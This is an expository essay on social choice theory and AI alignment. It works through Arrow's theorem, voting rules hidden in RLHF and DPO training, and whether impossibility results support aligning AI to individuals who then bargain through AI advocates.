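# Do social choice impossibility results support aligning AI to individuals?

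## Aggregate targets, individual targets and Arrow's theorem

AI alignment means making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. But people disagree about politics, religion, risk and what counts as a helpful answer, so anyone who builds an AI system for many users has to decide whose values it will serve.

Social choice theory studies how a group can make a collective decision when its members want different things. In its best-known result, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining many people's rankings into one collective ranking can meet a short list of conditions that each look mild. Some people conclude that any single combined objective for AI is arbitrary, so each AI system should serve one person, and when people's wishes conflict, their systems should bargain. Whether the theorem supports this conclusion depends on exactly what Arrow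 proved and on what bargaining is.

An aggregate target is a single objective for an AI system that combines the values of many people. Per-person alignment instead aligns each AI system to one individual, its principal, and leaves the systems to settle conflicts between people. Suppose the flat owners in a building share a maintenance budget and let AI manage it. With an aggregate target, they share one system, and somebody has to combine their wishes about the roof, the lift and the garden into a single objective. With per-person alignment, each owner has a system that argues for what she wants, and the systems negotiate over the money.

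Developers build today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, using something like the first design. They commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two outputs, the developers fit a "reward model" that predicts these picks, and they then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that this method assumes one true reward function behind all the judgements. If the judges disagree, fitting the reward model still combines their preferences, in a way that nobody chose and few could describe. Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles, does not avoid the problem, since somebody has to decide who contributes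 to the list and how to merge the contributions.

Some proposals fall between aligning AI to a whole population and aligning it to each individual. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and recommends that developers align systems narrowly to particular groups of users. This reduces the aggregation problem but doesn't eliminate it, because people within a group still disagree.

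### Rankings, rules and utilities

Social choice theory starts from a fixed set of alternatives, such as candidates, distributions of income or replies to a user's question, and a fixed, finite group of people. Each person ranks the alternatives. A preference profile is the list of everyone's rankings, and an aggregation rule is a procedure that takes any preference profile and returns a collective ranking or choice. A rule that returns a choice is called a social choice function. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) defines it as a function from profiles to non-empty sets of alternatives, where a set of two or more means a tie. Arrow worked with rules that return a whole ranking, which he called social welfare functions.

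For AI, even defining the alternatives is awkward. Conitzer and colleagues consider four options: every possible setting of a network's parameters, which no human could rank; a handful of sampled replies to one prompt, which is the usual practice; all possible replies; and probability distributions over replies. Arrow's theorem applies whichever of these a developer picks, as long as there are at least three alternatives and people could rank them in any order.

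Economists often write preferences as numbers, called utilities. With ordinal utility, only the order of the numbers counts, so 10, 9, 0 and 10, 1, 0 describe the same ranking of three alternatives. With cardinal utility, the gaps between the numbers count too, so the first list describes someone who hardly minds getting her second choice, and the second describes someone who minds a great deal. The zero and the unit of each person's scale are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

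The units of each person's utility are arbitrary, so the result of adding utilities across people can depend on the units chosen. Suppose Ana's utilities for two outputs are 10 and 4, and Ben's are 0 and 5. The first output has the higher total, 10 to 9. If Ben's utilities are written in units half the size, they become 0 and 10, and the second output has the higher total, 14 to 10, even though Ben's preferences haven't changed. The total is meaningful only if someone has fixed how Ben's units compare with Ana's. That requires an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another from a change.

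Arrow thought that comparing utilities between people made no sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), this is why his aggregation rules use only rankings. The economist Amartya Sen later added utilities to the same framework and found that cardinal utilities remove the impossibility only if they can be compared between people. Allowing such comparisons is one of several ways around the theorem.

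### Three outputs under four rules

In an example from Mishra's paper, a group of people rank three outputs of a language model, and their rankings fall into three blocks.

| Share of the group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
| 45% | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 1 |
| 25% | Output 3 | Output 1 | Output 2 |

If the developer uses plurality, the rule in many national elections, it trains the model to prefer the output with the most first-place rankings, which is output 2 with 45%.

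The Borda count uses each person's whole ranking. With three alternatives, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Per hundred people, output 2 wins again with 120 points, against 95 for output 3 and 85 for output 1 (60 from the first block and 25 from the third).

Instant runoff eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes and transfers them to the next choice on each ballot. It eliminates output 3 first. The 25% who chose output 3 all rank output 1 second, so output 1 rises to 55% and beats output 2, which stays at 45%.

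The fourth method compares the outputs two at a time and decides each comparison by majority vote. Output 1 beats output 2 by 55 to 45, and output 2 beats output 3 by 75 to 25, but output 3 beats output 1 by 70 to 30. The collective preference forms a cycle even though every individual's ranking is consistent. This pattern is called Condorcet's paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

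A circle lets whoever sets the order of the contests choose the result. Suppose the developer runs the contests in sequence, with the winner of the first meeting the remaining output. If outputs 1 and 2 meet first, output 1 wins and then loses to output 3. If 2 and 3 meet first, output 1 is the final winner, and if 3 and 1 meet first, output 2 is. In each case, the output that enters last wins.

Mishra's paper labels these results differently, crediting output 1 to "plurality" and output 2 to "majority" rule. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, uses the standard definitions, under which plurality gives output 2 and no output has a majority of first places. Mishra describes the majority rule as one that looks for a majority in a ranked vote. That sounds like instant runoff, which gives output 1, so Mishra probably swapped the two names. The example still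 shows that two familiar rules can give different answers to the same profile.

Conitzer and colleagues give another profile, with 23 voters and three alternatives, in which the rules disagree even more. Each alternative wins under some respectable rule: C under the Borda count, A under instant runoff, and B under ranked pairs. In a cycle like this one, ranked pairs drops the majority verdict with the smallest margin.

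AI developers may be using one of these rules without knowing it. Direct preference optimization is a training method that fits a language model to people's pairwise choices without a separate reward model. Stanford's *Aggregation* shows that, under certain assumptions, this training favours the replies that would most often beat a randomly drawn alternative, and that this win rate is equivalent to a Borda score. In Mishra's profile, if the three outputs are equally likely to come up, output 2 wins 60% of its comparisons, output 3 wins 47.5% and output 1 wins 42.5%. The training would therefore push the model towards output 2, even though 55% of the people prefer output 1 to it. The assumptions are strong and, according to the chapter, often fail in practice. For instance, developers may show annotators some kinds of reply more often than others, or the statistical model of people's choices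 may be wrong. In that case the training may not follow any recognisable voting rule.

### What Arrow proved

Condorcet, Borda and their successors studied how particular rules behaved. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. The now standard version has five conditions.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible preference profile.
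- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking of the alternatives, possibly with ties. Complete means that it compares every pair. Transitive means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z, which excludes cycles.
- Pareto condition: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y. If everybody compares these two the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of the two is the same in both.
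- No dictator: there is no person whose strict preference between any two alternatives always becomes the collective preference, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem: if there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions.

The first condition requires the rule to handle every possible profile of preferences, because people choose the rule before they know what everyone's preferences will be. With three people and three alternatives, and ties allowed, there are 2,197 possible profiles. Mishra's list of axioms omits this condition, but the theorem needs it, because majority voting satisfies the other four on a suitably restricted set of profiles.

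The Borda count shows what independence forbids. If the 45% block in the table changes its mind about output 3 and now ranks the outputs 2, 1, 3, nobody has changed their view of 1 against 2. But output 1 gains 45 points, which takes it to 130, while output 2 stays at 120. The collective ranking of 1 and 2 has flipped because some people think less of output 3. Plurality and instant runoff also violate independence, under other changes to people's rankings. Pairwise majority voting satisfies it, since each result depends only on how people rank the two alternatives being compared, but it fails the social ordering condition.

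Independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps the set of alternatives fixed and varies voters' preferences. It is easily confused with a condition about removing alternatives, and Arrow encouraged the confusion with the example he used to motivate it. In his example, a candidate dies after the poll, and the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. There the candidates change while the preferences stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the example apparently does not fit the condition. The word "irrelevant" is also misleading, because the third alternative may be a live option that everybody cares about.

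"Dictator" is also a technical term. It means someone whose preferences the collective result always matches, whether or not that person has any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-member committee that votes by majority, where one member always copies the preferences of whoever sits next to him. He is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator even though he leads nobody. This can happen only because his copying rules out some profiles. If every profile is possible, then in some of them a dictator disagrees with everybody else and the result still matches her preferences, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

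*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos 2005) proves the theorem in about a page by finding one person whose change of mind changes the collective ranking, then showing that she always gets her way. The proof starts with a profile in which everyone ranks some alternative b last, so the Pareto condition puts b last collectively. People then move b from the bottom of their rankings to the top, one at a time. At the end b is first for everyone and so first collectively, which means that the collective position of b must change at some person's turn. Call her Nadia. If b then sat between a and c in the collective ranking, everyone could move c above a without changing any comparison with b. Transitivity would keep a at least level with c, but the Pareto condition would put c above a, a contradiction. So at Nadia's turn b jumps from the bottom of the collective ranking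 to the top. Now suppose Nadia ranks a above b and b above c, while everybody else orders a and c however they like and keeps b at its extreme place in their rankings. The individual comparisons between a and b are as they were just before Nadia's switch, so a comes out above b. Those between b and c are as they were just after it, so b comes out above c. By transitivity a comes out above c, although Nadia may be the only person who wants that. Independence extends this result to every profile in which she prefers a to c. The same argument with a different alternative in place of b covers the remaining pairs, so Nadia is a dictator.

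An older proof works by shrinking groups. A group is decisive if its members get their way whenever they all agree. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) contains the key step, which is that when a decisive group is split in two, one of the parts is also decisive. In a finite population, repeated splitting eventually leaves a single decisive person, but an infinite group can be split forever. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, notes that with infinitely many people the other conditions no longer guarantee an individual dictator. This exception doesn't apply to AI systems, which have finitely many human users.

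The requirement of at least three alternatives matters more. With only two, cycles are impossible and majority voting does very well. Grossi presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, with two alternatives and an odd number of voters, simple majority is the only rule that always names one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and never makes a winner lose because a voter ranks it higher. The difficulty begins with three alternatives, and an AI system that writes free text always has at least three possible responses.

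People sometimes introduce Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox, and *From Condorcet’s paradox to Arrow* (D’Antoni, 2024) shows that it is one. With three people, three alternatives and no ties, there are 216 profiles and more than 10 to the power of 168 ways to assign a collective ranking to every profile. The Pareto condition and independence, with limited use of transitivity, leave only eight. Three are dictatorships, one for each person. The other five are majority rule, a minority rule that sides with the smaller camp unless all three people agree, and three contrarian rules, each of which reverses one person's preferences unless all three agree. Each of these five produces a cycle at some profile.

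The rule that contradicts the first person whenever anyone disagrees with her produces a cycle if she ranks the alternatives z, y, x, the second person ranks them y, z, x and the third z, x, y. She prefers y to x but the third person disagrees, so the rule puts x above y. She prefers z to y but the second person disagrees, so it puts y above z. All three prefer z to x, so it must also put z above x, which completes the cycle. D'Antoni proves that for larger groups, too, every non-dictatorial rule that meets the Pareto condition and independence has a profile that produces a cycle, and shows how to find it. That proof covers only strict rankings; *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) extends the connection to rankings with ties.

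So the problem behind the cycle in Mishra's table is not limited to majority voting. A developer who wants a collective ranking of outputs, based only on individual rankings and whatever people's preferences may be, must give up one of the five conditions. Arrow called the conditions value judgements and thought they were open to dispute. His proof does not settle whether an AI developer should accept all of them.

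### Bargaining problems

Per-person alignment requires the AI systems to reach an agreement rather than produce a collective ranking, and economists model this situation as a bargaining problem. Formally, a bargaining problem is a pair (F, d). The feasible set F contains the outcomes the parties could bring about by agreeing, each represented as a list of utilities with one number for each party. The fallback point d is the list of utilities they get if they do not agree.

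Take two owners from the building with the shared budget, one on the top floor and one on the ground floor. If their AI systems cannot agree, the money stays in the bank and the roof keeps leaking. Say this gives the top-floor owner a utility of 0 and the ground-floor owner a utility of 3. Spending everything on the roof gives them 10 and 4, spending everything on the garden gives them 1 and 9, and an even split gives them 6 and 7. The feasible set F contains these three pairs and the pairs for every other division of the budget, and the fallback point d is (0, 3). As with Ana and Ben, the two owners' utilities are on separate scales, so we cannot compare the 10 with the 9 to tell which owner would gain more from getting her way. The definition also does not specify which outcome the two systems will settle on. Bargaining theory therefore adds a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one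 agreement from the feasible set, given the fallback point.

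## The argument from impossibility to per-person alignment

The two owners' AI systems only have to agree on one outcome, without ranking the roof, the garden and the even split for the whole building. Bargaining can therefore seem like an alternative to anyone who thinks Arrow's theorem makes aggregate targets unworkable. The full argument has five premises.

1. No aggregation rule meets all of Arrow's conditions.
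2. So any aggregate target rests on an arbitrary choice of rule.
3. Nobody should aim a powerful AI system at an arbitrary target.
4. One person's values are a well-defined target.
5. AI systems aligned to individuals can settle conflicts by bargaining, and bargaining needs no aggregation rule.

Conclusion: developers should align each AI system to one person and leave conflicts between people to bargaining.

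Only premise 1 is a theorem. Premise 2 is an interpretation of it. Arrow proved that every rule violates at least one condition, but not that all the violations are equally bad, which is roughly what one must believe to call the choice arbitrary. Premise 3 is a claim about what people ought to do. These three premises count against aggregate targets without favouring any replacement. The case for per-person alignment comes from premises 4 and 5. If one person's values were just as indeterminate, or if bargaining needed an arbitrary rule of its own, premise 3 would count against per-person alignment too.

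The argument also has a gap, because even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if no other option is at least as good. People who start from impossibility results have reached several other conclusions. Conitzer and colleagues, who also begin with Arrow, want developers to choose their aggregation rules more carefully. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) concludes that an advanced AI should not have a utility function. It relies on impossibility results about how to value populations of different sizes, and sets Arrow's theorem aside because the constraints behind it may not apply to AI systems. It names two such constraints, the lack of comparisons between people and the requirement that people have no incentive to misreport their preferences. Allowing such comparisons is a way around the theorem, but the requirement about misreporting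 is not among Arrow's conditions.

### Support for the premises

Nobody disputes premise 1, and it appeared early in the alignment literature. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raised the impossibility theorems in discussing "aggregationist" approaches, in which an AI system collects and combines people's ethical preferences.

The best evidence for premise 2 is how easily developers pick a voting rule by accident. Training on pairwise choices can amount to a Borda count. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers first replace the judges' split votes on each pair of replies with a single label for the majority's favourite. This looks like tidying the data, but the same training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. In Mishra's profile, the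 switch changes the result: Borda favours output 2, while Copeland leaves all three outputs tied because each wins one majority contest and loses one.

Developers often choose a rule by accident, but there may still be good reasons to choose one rule over another. Halpern and colleagues think social choice theory can help developers handle disagreement in explicit and principled ways.

Others are more pessimistic. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that humanity has no coherent collective objective beyond a wish to survive, which rules some things out but gives little positive direction. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that human values do not fix a unique target, and that asking for a fair process instead only moves the problem to defining one. This is close to premise 2, but Großmann would reject the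 conclusion about per-person alignment, because AI systems that are each well aligned can still do harm as a group.

Premise 4 is intuitively appealing. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), it is "relatively clear" what it means to assist one person, but much less clear what it means to assist several people with conflicting values. Yet the paper argues against equating a person's good with her preferences, so aligning AI to one person is not simple either. It also reports that AI researchers usually defend aggregate targets with a different theorem, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Under Harsanyi's conditions, the AI system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, with fixed weights. The theorem does not determine the weights, so a defender of premise 2 can make the same complaint about whoever sets them.

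### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment that help classify the argument's conclusion. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effects on other people. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, Mark develops a recommendation model that keeps people engaged on a social network but also increases political polarisation. If Mark finds out and carries on, the model is directly aligned but socially misaligned. If the polarisation dismays him, the model is directly misaligned too, because he gave it too narrow a goal.

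Per-person alignment is a special case of direct alignment. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" to mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, which is often a company. A chatbot that steers people towards its maker's products may be directly aligned with the maker but is not aligned to the person using it.

Direct and social alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. A successful bargain removes an externality in this sense, at least for the people who took part. Bargaining between directly aligned systems could therefore produce some social alignment without anyone having to write down society's goals. This is probably the most favourable reading of premise 5. Korinek and Balwit come close to it in a footnote, where they observe that letting people charge a fee for harm done to them is equivalent to taxing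 the harm and giving them the revenue, but they mostly look to social norms, laws and taxes.

Korinek and Balwit accept premise 1 but deny that it is a reason to give up on social alignment. If nearly everyone ranks A above B and A above C, but people cannot agree about B and C, a socially aligned system would choose A over either of the others and have no social preference to follow between B and C. In Arrow's terms, Korinek and Balwit give up completeness, and they expect larger groups to agree on fewer comparisons. They also don't take premise 4 for granted, since they count working out what a single operator wants among the main difficulties of direct alignment.

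### Separate worlds

People who give up on one target for everybody can replace it with one of three different designs. In the building with the shared budget, separate worlds would give each owner her own simulated building, with whatever roof and garden she likes. Group-specific models would give the ground-floor owners one system and the top-floor owners another. Bargaining advocates, the only design that fits the argument's conclusion, would give each owner her own negotiator in the one real building.

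*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes giving each person a separate world. Yampolskiy divides alignment with many people into three subproblems: learning each person's values, merging them, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that somebody will solve the first, sets aside the third, and calls merging the hardest. His proposal avoids merging by having superintelligent AI run a simulated universe for each person, realistic enough to pass for the real one, and keep adjusting it to that person's values. The other inhabitants could be simulated characters without minds, so a user could be a king or a villain without harming anyone else. Users who wanted real company could share a universe by accepting a common set of values. The shared universe would suit each of them less well, so Yampolskiy would give them the option of a "divorce".

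Yampolskiy cites Arrow only in passing, to support a view he draws mainly from moral philosophy, that it is probably impossible to merge people's preferences without sacrificing some people's interests. This is a different complaint from arbitrariness, because some people would still get less than they wanted even if everybody agreed on the correct rule. Mishra explicitly separates this familiar fact about outvoted minorities from what Arrow proved. So Yampolskiy accepts premise 1 and assumes something like premise 4, but he does not assert premises 2 or 3. He does not assert premise 5 either, because his scheme is designed to leave people with nothing to bargain over.

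Yampolskiy's proposal to give each person a simulated universe doesn't quite avoid collective choice, because all the universes would depend on the same physical resources. He puts a superintelligence in charge of the real world, where it would allocate "non-conflicting resources" to the simulations, and he admits that this is an area of concern. If two people together want more computing power than is available, their demands conflict, and someone has to decide how the superintelligence should divide it. That decision is again a collective choice, though over fewer things. Yampolskiy also worries that people with extreme preferences would try to sabotage other people's universes. He claims that his scheme is better for everybody except those who want other people's values to be less well served. Someone who would be horrified by what her neighbour does in his private universe might be one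 of them.

### Models for particular groups

Only one of Mishra's two policy recommendations points away from aggregate targets. The other is that developers should state their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes a model for its users. Two companies could hire judges with identical preferences and still train different models, because they combine the judgements by different rules. The simplest way to avoid confusion would be for all developers to adopt the same rule, although Mishra does not see how they would agree on one. Anyone who held premise 3 would have to object to this, since an arbitrarily chosen rule is still arbitrary when the whole industry uses it. Mishra's concern is that outsiders currently cannot tell which rule a developer used.

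The recommendation to build models "narrowly aligned to specific user groups" rests more on Sen's theorem about individual rights than on Arrow's theorem. Mishra infers from Sen's theorem that any model trained by democratic methods will go against every user's wishes in some respect. He therefore proposes giving smaller developers incentives to serve narrow sets of users, which would produce a family of models for particular groups and tasks. For example, once someone has defined racist speech, a developer could train a chatbot to avoid it, but could not expect the chatbot to suit the same users on gender, nationality or politics if the training did not cover those subjects.

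Mishra asserts premise 1 and a version of premise 2 (that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically), but not premises 3, 4 or 5. Mishra does not reduce groups to single people or have their models bargain. A school that has to install one chatbot for pupils from two groups would still have to decide which group's model to use, and Mishra offers no method for that.

### Advocates that bargain

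Krier's September 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the most detailed picture of bargaining advocates. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has a "personal advocate", an AI agent that learns what that person wants and makes deals with other people's agents. If your child has asthma, your agent asks a high price for letting diesel trucks into your street. A delivery company's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour and either pays you and your neighbours or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, everyone's agents lower their prices to clear the road.

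Krier never mentions Arrow. He argues that central planners lack the detailed knowledge that individuals have of their own circumstances, and that people could settle many conflicts themselves if bargaining were easier. The second point goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal if transaction costs were low. These are the costs of finding one another, negotiating and enforcing agreements, and in practice they prevent many deals that would benefit everyone involved. Krier expects AI agents to reduce them enormously. His argument doesn't depend on premises 1 to 3, so a mistake in Arrow's proof would not affect it.

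Krier doesn't assert premise 5 either, because his proposal includes aggregation rules. Under it, when a property developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier wants negotiations in which everyone has an equal vote, regardless of wealth. He leaves the choice of default rights to democratic politics and places each person's agent within limits set by the law and the company that provides the agent.

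On premise 4, Krier thinks the hardest part in practice is designing an agent that is aligned to its user and showing that it is. Sosebee (2026), who discusses Krier's essay in *Personal-Values Alignment Tech*, considers the problem largely unsolved. Premise 4 could still be true, since a goal can be well defined but hard to achieve.

Other supporters of AI negotiators also start from transaction costs. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) envisions agents that negotiate for people as their "faithful representatives". In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect such agents to make markets more efficient by lowering the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. They also warn of congestion and less transparent prices, and they treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

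### The complete argument

No author appears to have published all five premises as a single argument. The closest is a short student essay by aashishreddy, in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*. It restates Mishra's position in Korinek and Balwit's terms, arguing that social alignment is impossible because nobody can reliably identify society's goals. Korinek and Balwit reply that AI systems can follow the preferences most people share and respect basic rights where people disagree. The essay answers with Sen's theorem and concludes that developers should concentrate on "individually tailored AIs" while limiting the harm these do to others. It does not explain how these systems would settle their conflicts, so premise 5 is missing.

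The full argument therefore combines Mishra's diagnosis with Krier's remedy, a combination neither of them made. Because the remedy has independent support, refuting premise 2 would not show that bargaining advocates are a bad idea. Refuting premise 5 would not answer Mishra's objections to aggregate targets, since those objections do not depend on bargaining.

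## Does impossibility make every aggregate target arbitrary?

Premise 2 is that any choice of aggregation rule is arbitrary, because Arrow showed that every rule violates at least one of his conditions. The political scientist William Riker drew nearly the same conclusion about elections in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982).

Riker concluded that majority outcomes have no meaning as expressions of a popular will, for two reasons. First, reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, so he denied that any one winner is what the people want. Second, where majorities form a cycle, someone who controls the agenda or votes tactically can steer the result, and outsiders cannot tell when this has happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his followers regard government by the will of the people as an incoherent illusion. Riker still valued elections,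 but only because they let voters remove officials.

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986) that this defence of elections fails by Riker's own standard, because if results are meaningless, so is the removal of an official. They also thought that votes can express judgements about what would be best for everyone. A voting rule is then a way of finding the right answer, and it can be reliable even if it sometimes fails. This applies to some of the feedback AI developers collect. Conitzer and colleagues expect a wider range of judges to give more accurate feedback on truthfulness, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

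In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie reexamined the historical votes that Riker had presented as cycles and argued that the cycles weren't there. He also objected to the independence condition. In the 2000 American presidential election, independence would require the collective ranking of Gore and Bush to ignore what voters thought of Nader, who was on the ballot.

In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn give the most direct answer to premise 2. They argue that since no rule can satisfy every condition, any group that makes decisions has to trade some aims against others, and it owes its members an explanation of the trade. A choice that someone can justify by a stated principle is not arbitrary, even if a different principle would have led to a different choice. So premise 2 depends on whether there are good reasons to give up one of Arrow's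 conditions rather than another.

### Reasons for giving up a condition

Some ways of escaping the theorem are clearly bad. Suppose a developer requires strict collective preferences, but not ties, to be transitive. Allan Gibbard proved that every rule meeting the theorem's other conditions then creates an oligarchy, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree and whose members can each veto any strict preference they oppose. Conitzer and colleagues conclude from results like this one that if people submit only rankings, a developer who wants no dictators, oligarchs or vetoers has to weaken independence.

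One positive reason to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives is that where someone ranks a third alternative can indicate how strongly they prefer x to y. Eric Maskin (2025) proposed a weaker condition, under which the collective ranking of x and y may also depend on how many alternatives each voter places between them. The Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies this condition together with his others.

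Fairness provides another reason, in an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Bob envies Ann if he would prefer a distribution in which they swapped baskets. Suppose somebody proposes moving an apple and an orange from Bob to Ann. To compare this proposal with the present distribution, a rule that counts envy against a distribution must use Ann's and Bob's rankings of each distribution against its swapped version, which independence does not allow.

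A developer can also collect more than rankings. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that which rules are then available depends on how we can compare people's utilities. If we can compare people's gains and losses but not how well off they are, adding up utilities is the only rule that handles every profile of utilities, treats everyone alike, and satisfies independence and a strong Pareto condition. If we can compare how well off people are but not their gains and losses, a few further conditions lead to a rule that gives priority to the worst-off person. These rules can choose different outputs. If Ana's utilities for two outputs are 10 and 4, and Ben's are 0 and 5, adding utilities favors the first output, with a total of 10 rather than 9. Giving priority to the worst-off person favors the second, where that person has 4 rather than 0.

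Developers must therefore decide which comparisons make sense, and they need suitable data. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each judge compares only one pair of replies, an indifferent population can look exactly like one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per judge are enough to tell such populations apart. The time a judge takes to choose may also indicate how strongly she feels.

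Grades require less than this. If judges call replies "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", a developer can rank the replies by their median grades. With an odd number of judges, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when they are rewritten for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left this possibility out. But the judges must mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their thresholds for awarding a grade can differ arbitrarily, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

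### Preferences along one scale

The theorem also assumes that people might rank the options in any order, but sometimes we know that certain rankings won't occur. Suppose the possible replies to a medical question differ only in how many warnings they contain. Each judge has a favourite number, and likes a reply less the further it is from that number in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

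Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works well here. Suppose an odd number of judges are lined up by their favourite number of warnings. If the middle judge's favourite faces a reply with more warnings, she and everyone who wants fewer will vote for her favourite, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to a reply with fewer warnings. Her favourite therefore beats every other reply, and Black proved that the majority's ranking of the rest contains no cycles either.

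The profile in Mishra's table is not single-peaked. If it were, the middle of the three outputs would be nobody's last choice, but each output is last for some block. Cycles can also return when replies differ in two ways at once, for example in their warnings and their politics. Single-peaked preferences are therefore a good reason to use majority voting on some narrow questions about an AI system's behaviour, but not on all of them. Discussion may widen the range of such questions a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked.

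### How often the problem arises

With three people, three alternatives and no ties, 12 of the 216 possible profiles (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance that no alternative beats all the others rises towards about 8.8% as the number of voters grows. With five alternatives, the limit is about 25%, and it approaches 100% as the number of alternatives increases.

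Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann, who study the statistics of elections, observe that nobody believes models in which voters rank candidates at random describe actual voters. They examined 883 three-candidate contests taken from real ranked ballots and found cycles in fewer than 1%. This is only a rough guide to AI feedback, since a language model can produce far more than three replies and the people judging them may disagree on many issues at once.

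Even without a cycle, rules can disagree, which was the first of Riker's two complaints. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) measured how badly common rules violate Arrow's conditions, using 1,070 Scottish local elections. To score independence, they remove each candidate in turn, rerun the rule and count how many pairs of the remaining candidates change order. Strictly speaking, this tests the condition about removing alternatives rather than Arrow's own, though they treat the two as equivalent. Their other score extends the Pareto condition to majorities and depends on the pair of candidates for which the fewest voters agree with the final ranking.

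One of the elections, in Renfrewshire in 2022, had five candidates and no cycle. Removing each candidate in turn leaves 30 comparisons to check. The table shows the published scores converted to counts and percentages. Scotland uses single transferable vote, a version of instant runoff that fills several seats. The approval rules give a point to each of a voter's top two or top three candidates.

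| Rule | Comparisons that change, out of 30 | Lowest agreement on any pair |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 | at least 50% |
| Top-two approval | 2 | at least 50% |
| Top-three approval | 3 | about 43% |
| Plurality | 6 | about 31% |
| Single transferable vote | 8 | about 31% |

All five rules put the same candidate first, but they produced three different rankings of the other four. Plurality and single transferable vote each placed one candidate above another when only about 31% of voters agreed with that order. Across the whole dataset, the Borda count most often had the highest scores on both measures.

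Sana and colleagues offer these measurements as a partial answer to Mishra, who asked only whether a rule satisfies each condition perfectly. They do not conclude that everyone should use the Borda count. Rules get a better second score when they follow majorities, so a developer who wants substantial minorities to have some influence may prefer a rule that scores worse. The comparison also puts single transferable vote at a disadvantage, because it tests how well the rule ranks all the candidates, while Scotland uses it to elect three or four councillors at a time. Still, a developer can now say how much stability it gives up by choosing one rule over another, which suggests that the choice is not arbitrary.

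### The rule inside preference training

Premise 2 has better support where developers adopt a Borda count by accident. Halpern and colleagues prove that the reward models in standard RLHF also put replies in Borda order. A reward model uses the gap between two replies' scores to predict how often judges will prefer one to the other. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the scores rank the replies by how often they win, which is their Borda order. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any reply any score.

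The Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate. That is defensible for a general-purpose chatbot, although critics complain that it rewards blandness. But real training departs from the Borda count in ways that are harder to defend.

One problem is that a language model often produces the same answer in several wordings, and the Borda count is sensitive to how many of them the developer samples. If the developer samples three wordings of output 1 in Mishra's profile instead of one, output 2's win rate falls from 60% to 52.5%, while output 3's rises to 58.75%. Output 3 now comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed a correction that gives less weight to replies that are similar to many others, but the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

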